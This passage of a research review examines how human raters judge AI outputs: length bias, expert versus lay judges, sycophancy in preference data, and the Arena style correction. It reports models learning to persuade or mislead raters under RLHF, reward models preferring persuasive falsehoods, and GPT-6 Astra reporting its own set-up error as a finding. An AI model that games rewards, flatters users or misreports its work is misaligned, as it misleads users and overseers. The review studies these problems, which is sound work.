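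It is less clear that the missing text caused the original result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again with the newer model and new prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, which suggests that the choice of model or prompt mattered too. They concluded that there was no reward hacking, which they defined as a rising reward with falling accuracy. That definition is narrow, since a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat may still be learning to persuade. They did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown whether the new models' arguments would have fooled people.

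The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model that never sees the article is a fair imitation of them. They also noted that many developers cut long inputs, and that the team had never rewarded deception directly. A commenter on the critique objected that the original paper had presented its methods as standard practice, and that other researchers had cited it as a natural example of the problem.

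The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about what happens when a model cannot find the right answer and the reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This could also happen with questions that are too hard for both the model and the reward.

The programming result is more robust, although the experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. But the result comes from only ten raters, the increase in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the reward came from a pair of easy tests rather than a model trained on comparisons.

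### Lawyers compare and score the same kind of work

The raters in both studies judged each output separately. People may judge more accurately when they choose between two. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing lawyers' choices with their scores on a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points.

The team recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the rest came through the data company Snorkel AI. The 30 tasks were typical of work at large commercial firms, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for a first client interview. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task.

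The researchers had no answer key for quality, so they built differences in quality into the answers. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including depth of analysis, precision and willingness to take a position. A lawyer's judgement counted as correct if it favoured the answer with the higher intended quality. The differences were deliberately subtle. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, preferred the excellent answer to the good one only 69% of the time.

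For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, which produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. When they compared answers, they preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they used the rubric, they gave that answer the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while a rubric score took 4.7.

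The difference was much larger when the researchers combined the judgements on each task. Across tasks, the ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rubrics. The correlation can be this high even if individual lawyers are often wrong, because each pair of quality levels on each task was compared 17 times on average. If each comparison were independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling averages out random errors, but it preserves any bias that the lawyers share.

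The rubrics may have done badly because they measured the wrong things. About three quarters of the time, answers at different quality levels got the same points on a given criterion. Lawyers may also recognise persuasive force or good strategic judgement without being able to list what it consists of. Yang and colleagues consider this plausible but couldn't distinguish it from the possibility that comparing is simply less demanding, or that these rubrics were a poor match for the differences they had created between answers. Eight language models they tested as judges also did better with comparisons than with rubrics.

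#### How much of the advantage was length

In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the answer intended to be better also had more words, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers weren't just picking the longer answer, or they would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. They also didn't prefer the longer answer more often when the difference in length was greater. But because length and intended quality were so closely tied, these data couldn't show how much length had influenced the lawyers.

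The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge another 300 pairs. Each pair contained an excellent answer that the lawyer had judged before and a new, longer version of the weaker answer from the original pair. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, Claude wrote a new answer of about 1,400 words at the weaker one's level of quality. The lawyers had preferred the excellent answers 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but they preferred them only 43.7% of the time in the new ones.

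To estimate the role of length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

original win rate = 0.5 + Q + L

reversed win rate = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. The lawyers' original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so about 66% of it was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

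Yang and colleagues warn that this share is not necessarily bias. A longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, explain the reasoning more fully and pay closer attention to detail, all of which a client might want. Rewriting the weaker answers also changed more than their length. If Claude used the extra words for useful analysis, some of the new answers may have been better than the excellent ones. A cleaner test, which the study did not include, would lengthen an answer without adding new points.

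The result still weakens the case for comparisons over rubrics. In this model, lawyers would prefer the excellent answer about 57% of the time if both answers were equally long, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. But the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and longer answers can score higher on rubrics too, since they have more chances to meet each criterion. The lawyers didn't score the lengthened answers with rubrics, so the study can't show whether comparisons would keep any advantage once length no longer favoured the better answer.

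The same doubt applies to the speed of comparisons. The researchers note that lawyers may have finished faster partly because they used shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer.

### Why the form of a question changes the answer

People can reverse their preferences when a researcher changes how they express them. Christopher Hsee's *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) describes an experiment with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. People who saw both offered $27 for the torn dictionary and $19 for the intact one.

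Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that 20,000 is more. A torn cover looks bad even without a comparison. Seeing both dictionaries led people to give more weight to the number of entries, which matters more than the cover to someone who wants to look things up.

This supports the view that comparisons can carry information that other judgements lack. The physician who answered the head-injury question may have thought a list of warning signs was enough, and a reader who saw only that reply might have agreed. A rater who also sees the chatbot's answer can easily notice that the physician gave no advice about rest, even without more medical skill than the physician.

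The same mechanism can also strengthen a surface cue, because side-by-side judgement makes differences easier to see whether or not they matter. Readers may not notice that a single answer has 600 words, but they can easily see that it is half as long as the one beside it. The difference in Hsee's experiment was useful, but nobody knows how much of the difference in length in JudgmentBench was useful.

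Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic studied a different change of format in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). They described two road-safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One would cut deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives.

Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Someone who filled in $40 million as the cost of the programme with fewer deaths, for example, would presumably reject it at $55 million. Only 4% of the responses implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

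Tversky and colleagues explained this by arguing that people rely more on the most important attribute when they choose than when they match. Choosing encourages people to use a simple argument, such as that lives matter more than money, whereas matching requires them to work out how much money a given number of lives is worth.

Writing a demonstration resembles the matching task in that the person has to produce a response instead of picking one. But filling in a number took no special skill, and lives and money are both legitimate concerns, so the reversal can be explained without a lack of ability or a weakness for surface cues. The experiment supports the possibility that people weigh the same considerations differently depending on how they respond, in which case there may be no single reward behind both kinds of data. It therefore doesn't clearly favour either side of the debate about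 demonstrations and comparisons.

Its implications for language models depend on which attribute raters consider most important. If that attribute is accuracy, comparisons might give accuracy more weight than demonstrations do. That would help only when raters can tell which answer is more accurate, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment often couldn't.

Data from language model training show a milder effect of format. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then say which they preferred and by how much. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. Some of this mismatch occurs because a five-point scale can't record small differences. Those small preferences could reflect real quality or surface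 cues, and the scores alone don't show which.

### What raters give as their reasons

Wang and colleagues also asked raters to explain each preference in writing. The instructions told them to prioritise following the prompt, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They were supposed to look up facts they weren't sure of, penalise needless length, and choose the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. At least three people judged most pairs.

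A language model then classified 6,618 of the explanations by what they discussed. About 78% mentioned helpfulness or understanding, and 61% mentioned correctness or completeness. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% mentioned whether an answer matched the user's views or writing style. The researchers took this as a sign that their instructions had kept raters focused on substance.

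The result is encouraging, but the reasons people give may not be what caused their choices. These raters knew which reasons the researchers considered good. Someone who trusts an answer because it sounds confident will probably describe it as more accurate, not more assertive. Only 0.3% of the explanations mentioned an authoritative or assertive tone, although Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone made other raters overlook errors. To test whether the instructions reduced the effect of tone, researchers would have to vary the tone and see whether the choices changed.

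About 24% of the explanations also discussed whether an answer was wordy or concise, which the researchers counted separately from style. Some of those raters may have been following the instruction to penalise needless length.

Raters also slightly preferred the second answer, which won 41.6% of the time against 36.5% for the first. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, since these also got higher helpfulness scores. But Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may also have favoured the answer they had read most recently, though they would be unlikely to give this as a reason.

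### Helping raters find hidden flaws

A more direct test of whether raters can improve is to hide a known flaw and see who finds it. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect, and to record the flaw. Other labelers then looked for problems in these summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms written by a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

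Labelers working alone found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. They had no time limit and were told to keep looking until they were confident of finding every problem in at least 90% of cases. Care was evidently not enough, although they were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

With the model's criticisms, labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time. The people who had written the flawed summaries judged 71% of the labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% when labelers had no help, which suggests that labelers weren't simply accepting everything the model wrote. Labelers with help took only slightly longer, mainly because they wrote down more problems.

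Help also lowered labelers' scores for ordinary summaries written by the model itself. Unaided labelers found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7, while labelers with help found something 78% of the time and gave an average of 4.9. A reward learned from the unaided scores would therefore have been too high for these summaries if most of the additional criticisms were valid.

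This supports Leike's hope that AI assistance can make people better judges, but labelers who had help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model's criticisms may not have mentioned those flaws, so the test doesn't show how often people reject a correct warning. The planted flaws were also limited to what a person thought of while writing a single summary, and the errors that RLHF favours may be harder for both people and models to detect.

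The study also didn't test whether criticisms improve comparisons. Saunders and colleagues first tried a version in which labelers compared answers, but found it harder to work with, so they asked labelers to look for flaws instead.

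## Human work and model work judged side by side

If training on comparisons can make a model better than its demonstrators, people should sometimes prefer the model's work to the demonstrators' work. Researchers can check this by showing judges human work and model work on the same task. The results vary widely, partly because studies differ in who did the human work, how hard they tried and who the judges were.

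### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI had an early success with comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Many people who post long stories on Reddit add a one- or two-sentence summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The team treated these summaries as demonstrations and fine-tuned language models on them. Hired labelers then made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, which the team used for RLHF.

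The team supervised its labelers more closely than Ziegler and colleagues had the year before. It paid them by the hour, showed them which summaries the researchers preferred and why, and dismissed those who did worst. Labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they read the post, which exposed vague wording. They were then supposed to pick the summary that best conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary.

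A model trained only on the posters' summaries did slightly worse than the posters, with labelers preferring its summaries to theirs 43% of the time. A model a tenth of its size that had also learned from human comparisons won 61% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way won about 70%.

In one example, a 20-year-old asks for advice before a date at the beach. The poster's own summary mentions a three-year relationship and ends "terrified. What to bring with me, what to do?" The trained model's summary leaves out the relationship but adds that the date is tomorrow, that the poster will cycle there, and that the poster is excited as well as nervous.

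#### How much of the lead was length

The trained models had learned to write summaries close to the upper length limit, so some of their lead could have come from length alone. To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula to the labelers' choices:

log odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + c · log(length of A / length of B)

Here s is a score for whoever wrote the summary, whether a particular model or the Reddit posters, and c measures how strongly labelers favoured longer summaries. Setting the last term to zero predicts what labelers would choose if both summaries were equally long, and it lowers the largest model's win rate from about 70% to about 65%. Length therefore accounts for about a quarter of the model's lead over 50%, compared with about two thirds in the lawyers' length-reversal experiment. The team had kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which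 limited how much longer the models' summaries could be.

The formula doesn't correct for surface cues other than length, such as a confident tone. But when labelers scored summaries on separate qualities, the trained models' clearest gain over models without comparison training was in coverage. Their summaries included more of the important information, which is a good use of extra words.

Another test suggests that the reward model was more biased toward length than the labelers were. The team asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often other people and the reward model preferred the edited version.

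| Judge | All improving edits | Improving edits that shortened the summary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Largest reward model | 82.8% | 62.6% |

The reward model was almost as good as people at picking the better summary overall, but much worse when the better summary was the shorter one. People also did worse in those cases, possibly because edits that shortened a summary improved it less. But the reward model's drop was more than twice as large, so a developer who tests only the raters for length bias could underestimate the bias in the learned reward.

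Training hard against a reward model can also undo the benefit. With an earlier version of the reward model, summaries improved at first and then got worse as training continued, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries the labelers liked less. The labelers could still tell that the summaries had got worse, whereas the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments were fooled.

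#### Careful raters and casual writers

Ziegler and colleagues had doubted that the raters who train a model can also evaluate it fairly. Stiennon and colleagues partly addressed this doubt by judging some of the summaries themselves. In the final evaluation, labelers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. The labelers were therefore probably not relying on a shortcut that the researchers would have rejected, although both groups could have been swayed by the same surface cue.

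A bigger limitation is that the demonstrators had little reason to write good summaries by the labelers' standard. They were unpaid, had never seen the labelers' instructions, and were writing for forum users who could read the full post. In a fair test, Stiennon and colleagues would have paid trained labelers to spend as long writing summaries as they spent comparing them. They say this was too expensive, since the comparisons alone took thousands of hours. Their result shows that careful comparisons can improve on casual demonstrations, which is a much weaker claim than the Llama 2 team's conjecture that RLHF lets models write better than people.

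Stiennon and colleagues' work on news articles shows how misleading a weak human reference can be. The standard dataset uses the bullet-point highlights that news sites print with their articles as reference summaries. Labelers gave these highlights an average score of 5.54 out of 7, but gave 6.23 to a copy of the article's first three sentences. Length explains most of this difference, but the team estimated that the copied sentences would still score 5.68 if they were as short as the highlights.

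Copying three sentences takes no writing skill, so the result can't mean that journalists were unable to do better. They had written their highlights for a different purpose from the one the labelers were judging. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the copied text. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, and the researchers note that journalists often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that wasn't in the article.

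### Professional work

Comparing models with skilled, well-paid demonstrators is a harder test. For *GDPval*, another OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. The professionals supplied tasks based on their own work, along with a finished product for each. Examples in Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* include preparing a price quote for medical equipment, writing a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes, and answering an email about a government savings plan.

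Each task took a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then read the request and its reference files, ranked the unlabelled work and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour. The main results cover 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts judging 47.6% of its products to be as good as the professional's or better. The professionals had spent much longer on their work than the judges spent on each comparison, so carelessness is a less plausible explanation for this result than it was in the case of the Reddit posters. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

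The study doesn't test whether comparisons produced this ability. It evaluated finished models without separating the effect of training on comparisons from the effects of everything else their developers did. Testing this would require two versions of a model, one trained with comparisons and one without, as in the study of Reddit summaries.

#### Accuracy or formatting

Experts' written explanations suggest that both accuracy and appearance affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude still had the higher overall score. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions.

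Good formatting made the work more useful as well as more attractive, so the experts' choices don't simply show a preference for attractive work over accurate work. Before the team changed the prompt, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Someone would have to fix these before sending the files to a client. The models also had different tools, because the researchers ran Claude through its ordinary user interface so that it could use a new file-creation feature.

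The team then told GPT-5 to check its work, look at images of the finished pages and avoid unnecessary words. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. Because the instructions also covered correctness, some of the gain in win rate may have come from better content.

Experts could sometimes guess which product came from a model. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the writing. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert's opinion of AI may therefore have influenced some choices, either for or against the model's work.

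A win also doesn't guarantee that the work is good enough to use. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses the GDPval professionals' work to study how much energy AI uses, points out that a pairwise comparison measures only relative quality. If the professional made a serious mistake, a model can win with work that an employer would reject.

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models against its own standard for employees instead of against another person's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of tests in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

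The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the organisation would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it.

One task was to design a graphic, with many examples of Epoch's style to follow. Fable 5.1 made a chart cluttered with information, while a human designer made a simple one. In a research task, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of its test runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A rater who didn't check the set-up could easily have taken the mistake for an interesting result.

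The verdict was the same for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. They included the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's overall measure of model capability.

These results are compatible with the much better ones from GDPval. A model passes GDPval's test whenever its work is at least as good as one professional's, but it passes Epoch's only if the work needs no further revision. Epoch's tasks also leave more to the worker's judgement than GDPval's requests, which specify what the professional wants. And an employee can normally ask questions and revise a draft, which Epoch didn't allow the models to do.

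The lack of any passes is also less striking given how Epoch chose its tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on its first try. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the tasks that remain.

### Expert and lay readers of fiction

Studies of creative writing show that a verdict can depend heavily on who judges. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Judges chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked from prompts, the 28 expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, while 131 lay judges tended to prefer the AI's.

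A larger group of lay readers gave similar results in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a closely related study whose data may overlap with Chakrabarty and Dhillon's. The table covers models working from prompts. An odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured AI text over human text, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse. Kappa measures agreement between readers, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (complete).

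| | 28 MFA-trained readers | 516 general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Odds ratio, faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Kappa, writing quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Kappa, faithfulness to style | 0.58 | 0.10 |

The two groups disagreed most clearly about quality. General readers had no significant preference about which passage was closer to the author's style, but they thought the AI passages were better written. But they barely agreed with one another about individual passages. As with the lawyers, pooling their comparisons would reveal whatever preference they share, whether for clear prose or something superficial. The experts agreed with one another more, which could mean that they saw real differences in quality or had learned the same conventions.

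If a developer used the MFA writers' passages as demonstrations, expert raters would mostly prefer the human writing, consistent with the demonstrations, but lay raters' comparisons would conflict with them. That conflict would come from a difference between two groups of people, and it could arise even if each group judged exactly as well as it wrote.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* also reports that expert judges preferred the AI passages 62% of the time once the models had trained on the authors' complete works. In interviews, some of the writers said this had shaken their confidence in their own taste. Training on an author's books is learning from demonstrations, so the models moved past the MFA writers without any new comparisons. These demonstrations came from the famous authors, and the study doesn't show that the models wrote better than those authors. A model can do better than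 one group of people by imitating a more skilled group.

Earlier studies of AI fiction and poetry also disagree, and *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) groups some of them by who wrote and who judged. Ordinary readers preferred AI writing to that of average writers, and even to that of canonical authors such as Shakespeare. Critics preferred the novelist Patricio Pron's stories to GPT-4's. When writing students were both the writers and the judges, they rated human and AI work about equally. The paper's own analysis found a group of mostly lay readers who gave most weight to qualities such as readability, sentence complexity and varied vocabulary.

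### Separating the person from the task

In most of these studies, different people did the writing and the judging. Labelers disagreed with Reddit posters, one professional disagreed with another, and lay readers disagreed with trained writers. Any of these disagreements could arise because judging is easier than writing. But the judge may also have been more skilled or careful than the writer, worked from different instructions, or had different taste.

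In GDPval, two experts who judged the same products agreed only 71% of the time, although they had the same occupation, task and materials. This gives a rough idea of how much experts ordinarily disagree, and such disagreement probably accounts for some of the cases in which an expert rejects a colleague's work. *Joules-to-GDP* has a similar problem in comparing experts working alone with experts using AI, because different people did the two kinds of work.

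A cleaner experiment would have the same people write and judge answers to the same prompts. Each person would write an answer, with enough time and pay to do it well. Some weeks later, they would choose between their own answer and a model's, without labels and under the same instructions. If they still preferred the model's answer, the preference couldn't come from a difference in taste between writer and judge.

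That experiment would still not show whether people had recognised better work or been swayed by surface cues, so it would need two further steps. First, people would also judge a version of their own answer padded with extra words but no new content. If they often preferred the padded version, length alone could explain some of their other choices. Second, they would have the chance to revise their original answer after seeing the model's. If a physician adds a warning sign they had forgotten, they have recognised something useful. If they prefer the model's answer but change nothing in their own, they may have been swayed by its tone, or may want a chatbot to write differently from a doctor.

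Some existing studies partly match this design. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's 28 expert judges seem to have been the same people as their 28 writers, since the interviews covered how the writers felt about having preferred AI work. If so, the judges' preference for the fine-tuned models can't be due to the judges and writers being different groups of experts. But that preference doesn't show whether the AI passages were better or only more immediately appealing. In Bıyık and colleagues' robot-arm study, the same 15 people gave both demonstrations and comparisons, but the researchers didn't measure how often the two conflicted.

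In Stiennon and colleagues' editing test, labelers edited summaries, and other people judged the edits to be improvements 84.1% of the time. This suggests that people who work mainly as raters can also improve a draft. The labelers weren't asked to write summaries from scratch, so the test can't show how much starting from a draft helped.

Even the cleaner experiment would need an independent way to tell whether the revised answers were better. For medical advice, specialists could check each added fact against the evidence, taking as long as they needed. For fiction, the only check would be to ask more readers, and the result would again depend on which readers the researchers chose.

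## Evidence from preference datasets and deployed chatbots

Chatbot users judge answers by voting between two of them or pressing a thumbs-up button. Records of these judgements cover far more people and topics than an experiment can, and many of the users wrote the question themselves, so they know what they wanted. But the records rarely include a correct answer to check a judgement against. Two answers also usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether a user preferred one for its length or its content.

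### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy, or seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, is easier to judge than length because endorsing a false claim usually makes an answer worse, whereas a longer answer may well be better.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for sycophancy in three datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. The researchers used a language model to identify the claims in each user's message, assess whether they were valid, and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its labels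 for inappropriate agreement matched human labels on about 92% of 398 test examples.

In the table, a gap is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. The last row counts only agreement that the grader considered inappropriate.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
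| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap, inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Raters preferred the more agreeable answer in all three datasets, but often for a good reason. An assistant should agree with a user who is right, and in every dataset this preference was stronger on valid factual claims than it was overall. Raters also disliked needless contradiction. When only one of two answers in Chatbot Arena wrongly challenged the user, voters chose the other about 75% of the time.

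The gaps in the last row are small partly because, in most pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. When only one did, raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The raters' choices in the first two datasets could therefore make a model more sycophantic. But the sycophantic answers may have been better in other ways, and the study didn't train any models on the data.

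In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a regression on those features to predict which answer raters preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also rewarded truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences are partly responsible for sycophancy. However, their belief-matching feature didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where it was appropriate.

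Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the user was plainly wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write a persuasive answer endorsing each one, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts. People wrote short corrections without explanations. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher than the short correction 95% of the time.

A short correction resembles what a truthful but terse demonstrator would write, so the reward model wrongly contradicted the demonstrator when it preferred the falsehood. It was partly rewarding explanation, since it usually preferred the correction when the correction explained the user's mistake. On the hardest misconceptions, it still chose the falsehood over these corrections 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the corrections with explanations, but less reliably as the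 misconceptions got harder.

### Who judges, and under what instructions

The datasets differ most on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two groups had different roles in mind. An Arena voter may pick the answer they like, whereas someone in a study of values may think harder about what an assistant ought to say. Arena voters were also judging replies to their own claims.

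Other differences between the datasets could contribute. Arena usually pairs answers from two different models, and its users make different claims. Community Alignment's raters also don't always resist flattery. Among its American raters, the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, though from only 375 pairs. But Arena voters slightly preferred answers that challenged their invalid claims when they had signalled that they were open to disagreement.

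Instructions can also change what an AI rater rewards. For each of 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write one grading rubric that prioritised the value and another that prioritised its opposite. The rubric prioritising supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, although the request to Claude had not mentioned sycophancy. The team then trained copies of a small Llama model on the scores an AI judge gave using each rubric.

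For all 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often after training on the rubric that prioritised the value, at an average rate of 39.9% compared with 36.9% otherwise. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can encourage sycophancy, but not how often they do.

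### Raters without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether raters have preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of response: people may answer without having an opinion (a non-attitude), form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind (a constructed preference), misread the task (a measurement artifact), or report a preference they really hold.

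A single rating can't show which of these it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues look for consistency. A real preference should stay roughly the same when a person sees the same item again, in different words, or in a different order. It should also fit the person's views on related items. But someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all these checks, even though their ratings measure something the developer didn't intend.

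The researchers applied two of the checks to existing data. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains their ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various prompts are. When the same person had rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, and a reworded version at 0.

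When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The removed annotators had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the others, so their errors didn't cancel out. Some of that difference may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

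Both datasets contain ratings, and choosing between two answers may be easier than rating them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable on questions about values, where raters have to weigh considerations such as balance and helpfulness against each other. A rater with no settled view still has to choose, and may go by length or tone because they are easy to see. In such cases, demonstrations and comparisons may conflict without implying two different rewards, because the comparisons don't express a stable one. Demonstrators may also make up their minds as they write, but the researchers didn't test that.

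### Arena's correction for length and formatting

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes. In August 2024 its operators tried to separate what an answer said from how it looked. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which resembles Stiennon and colleagues' correction for length but has four style terms:

log odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

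Here s is a model's score. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each γ measures how strongly that difference predicts the vote. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths, divided by their sum. Comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives about 0.02, while comparing 40 tokens with 20 gives 0.33. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale to compare their effects.

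Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If the features were scaled by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

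The table shows how some models' ranks changed after the correction, both overall and on a set of harder prompts.

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Small changes in rank mean little, because removing a very small, carefully chosen fraction of Arena's votes can reorder the top models, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. But adjusting the rankings for answer length and formatting moved Grok-2 mini down 12 places and GPT-4o mini down five, which suggests that these two small models owed much of their position to long, heavily formatted answers.

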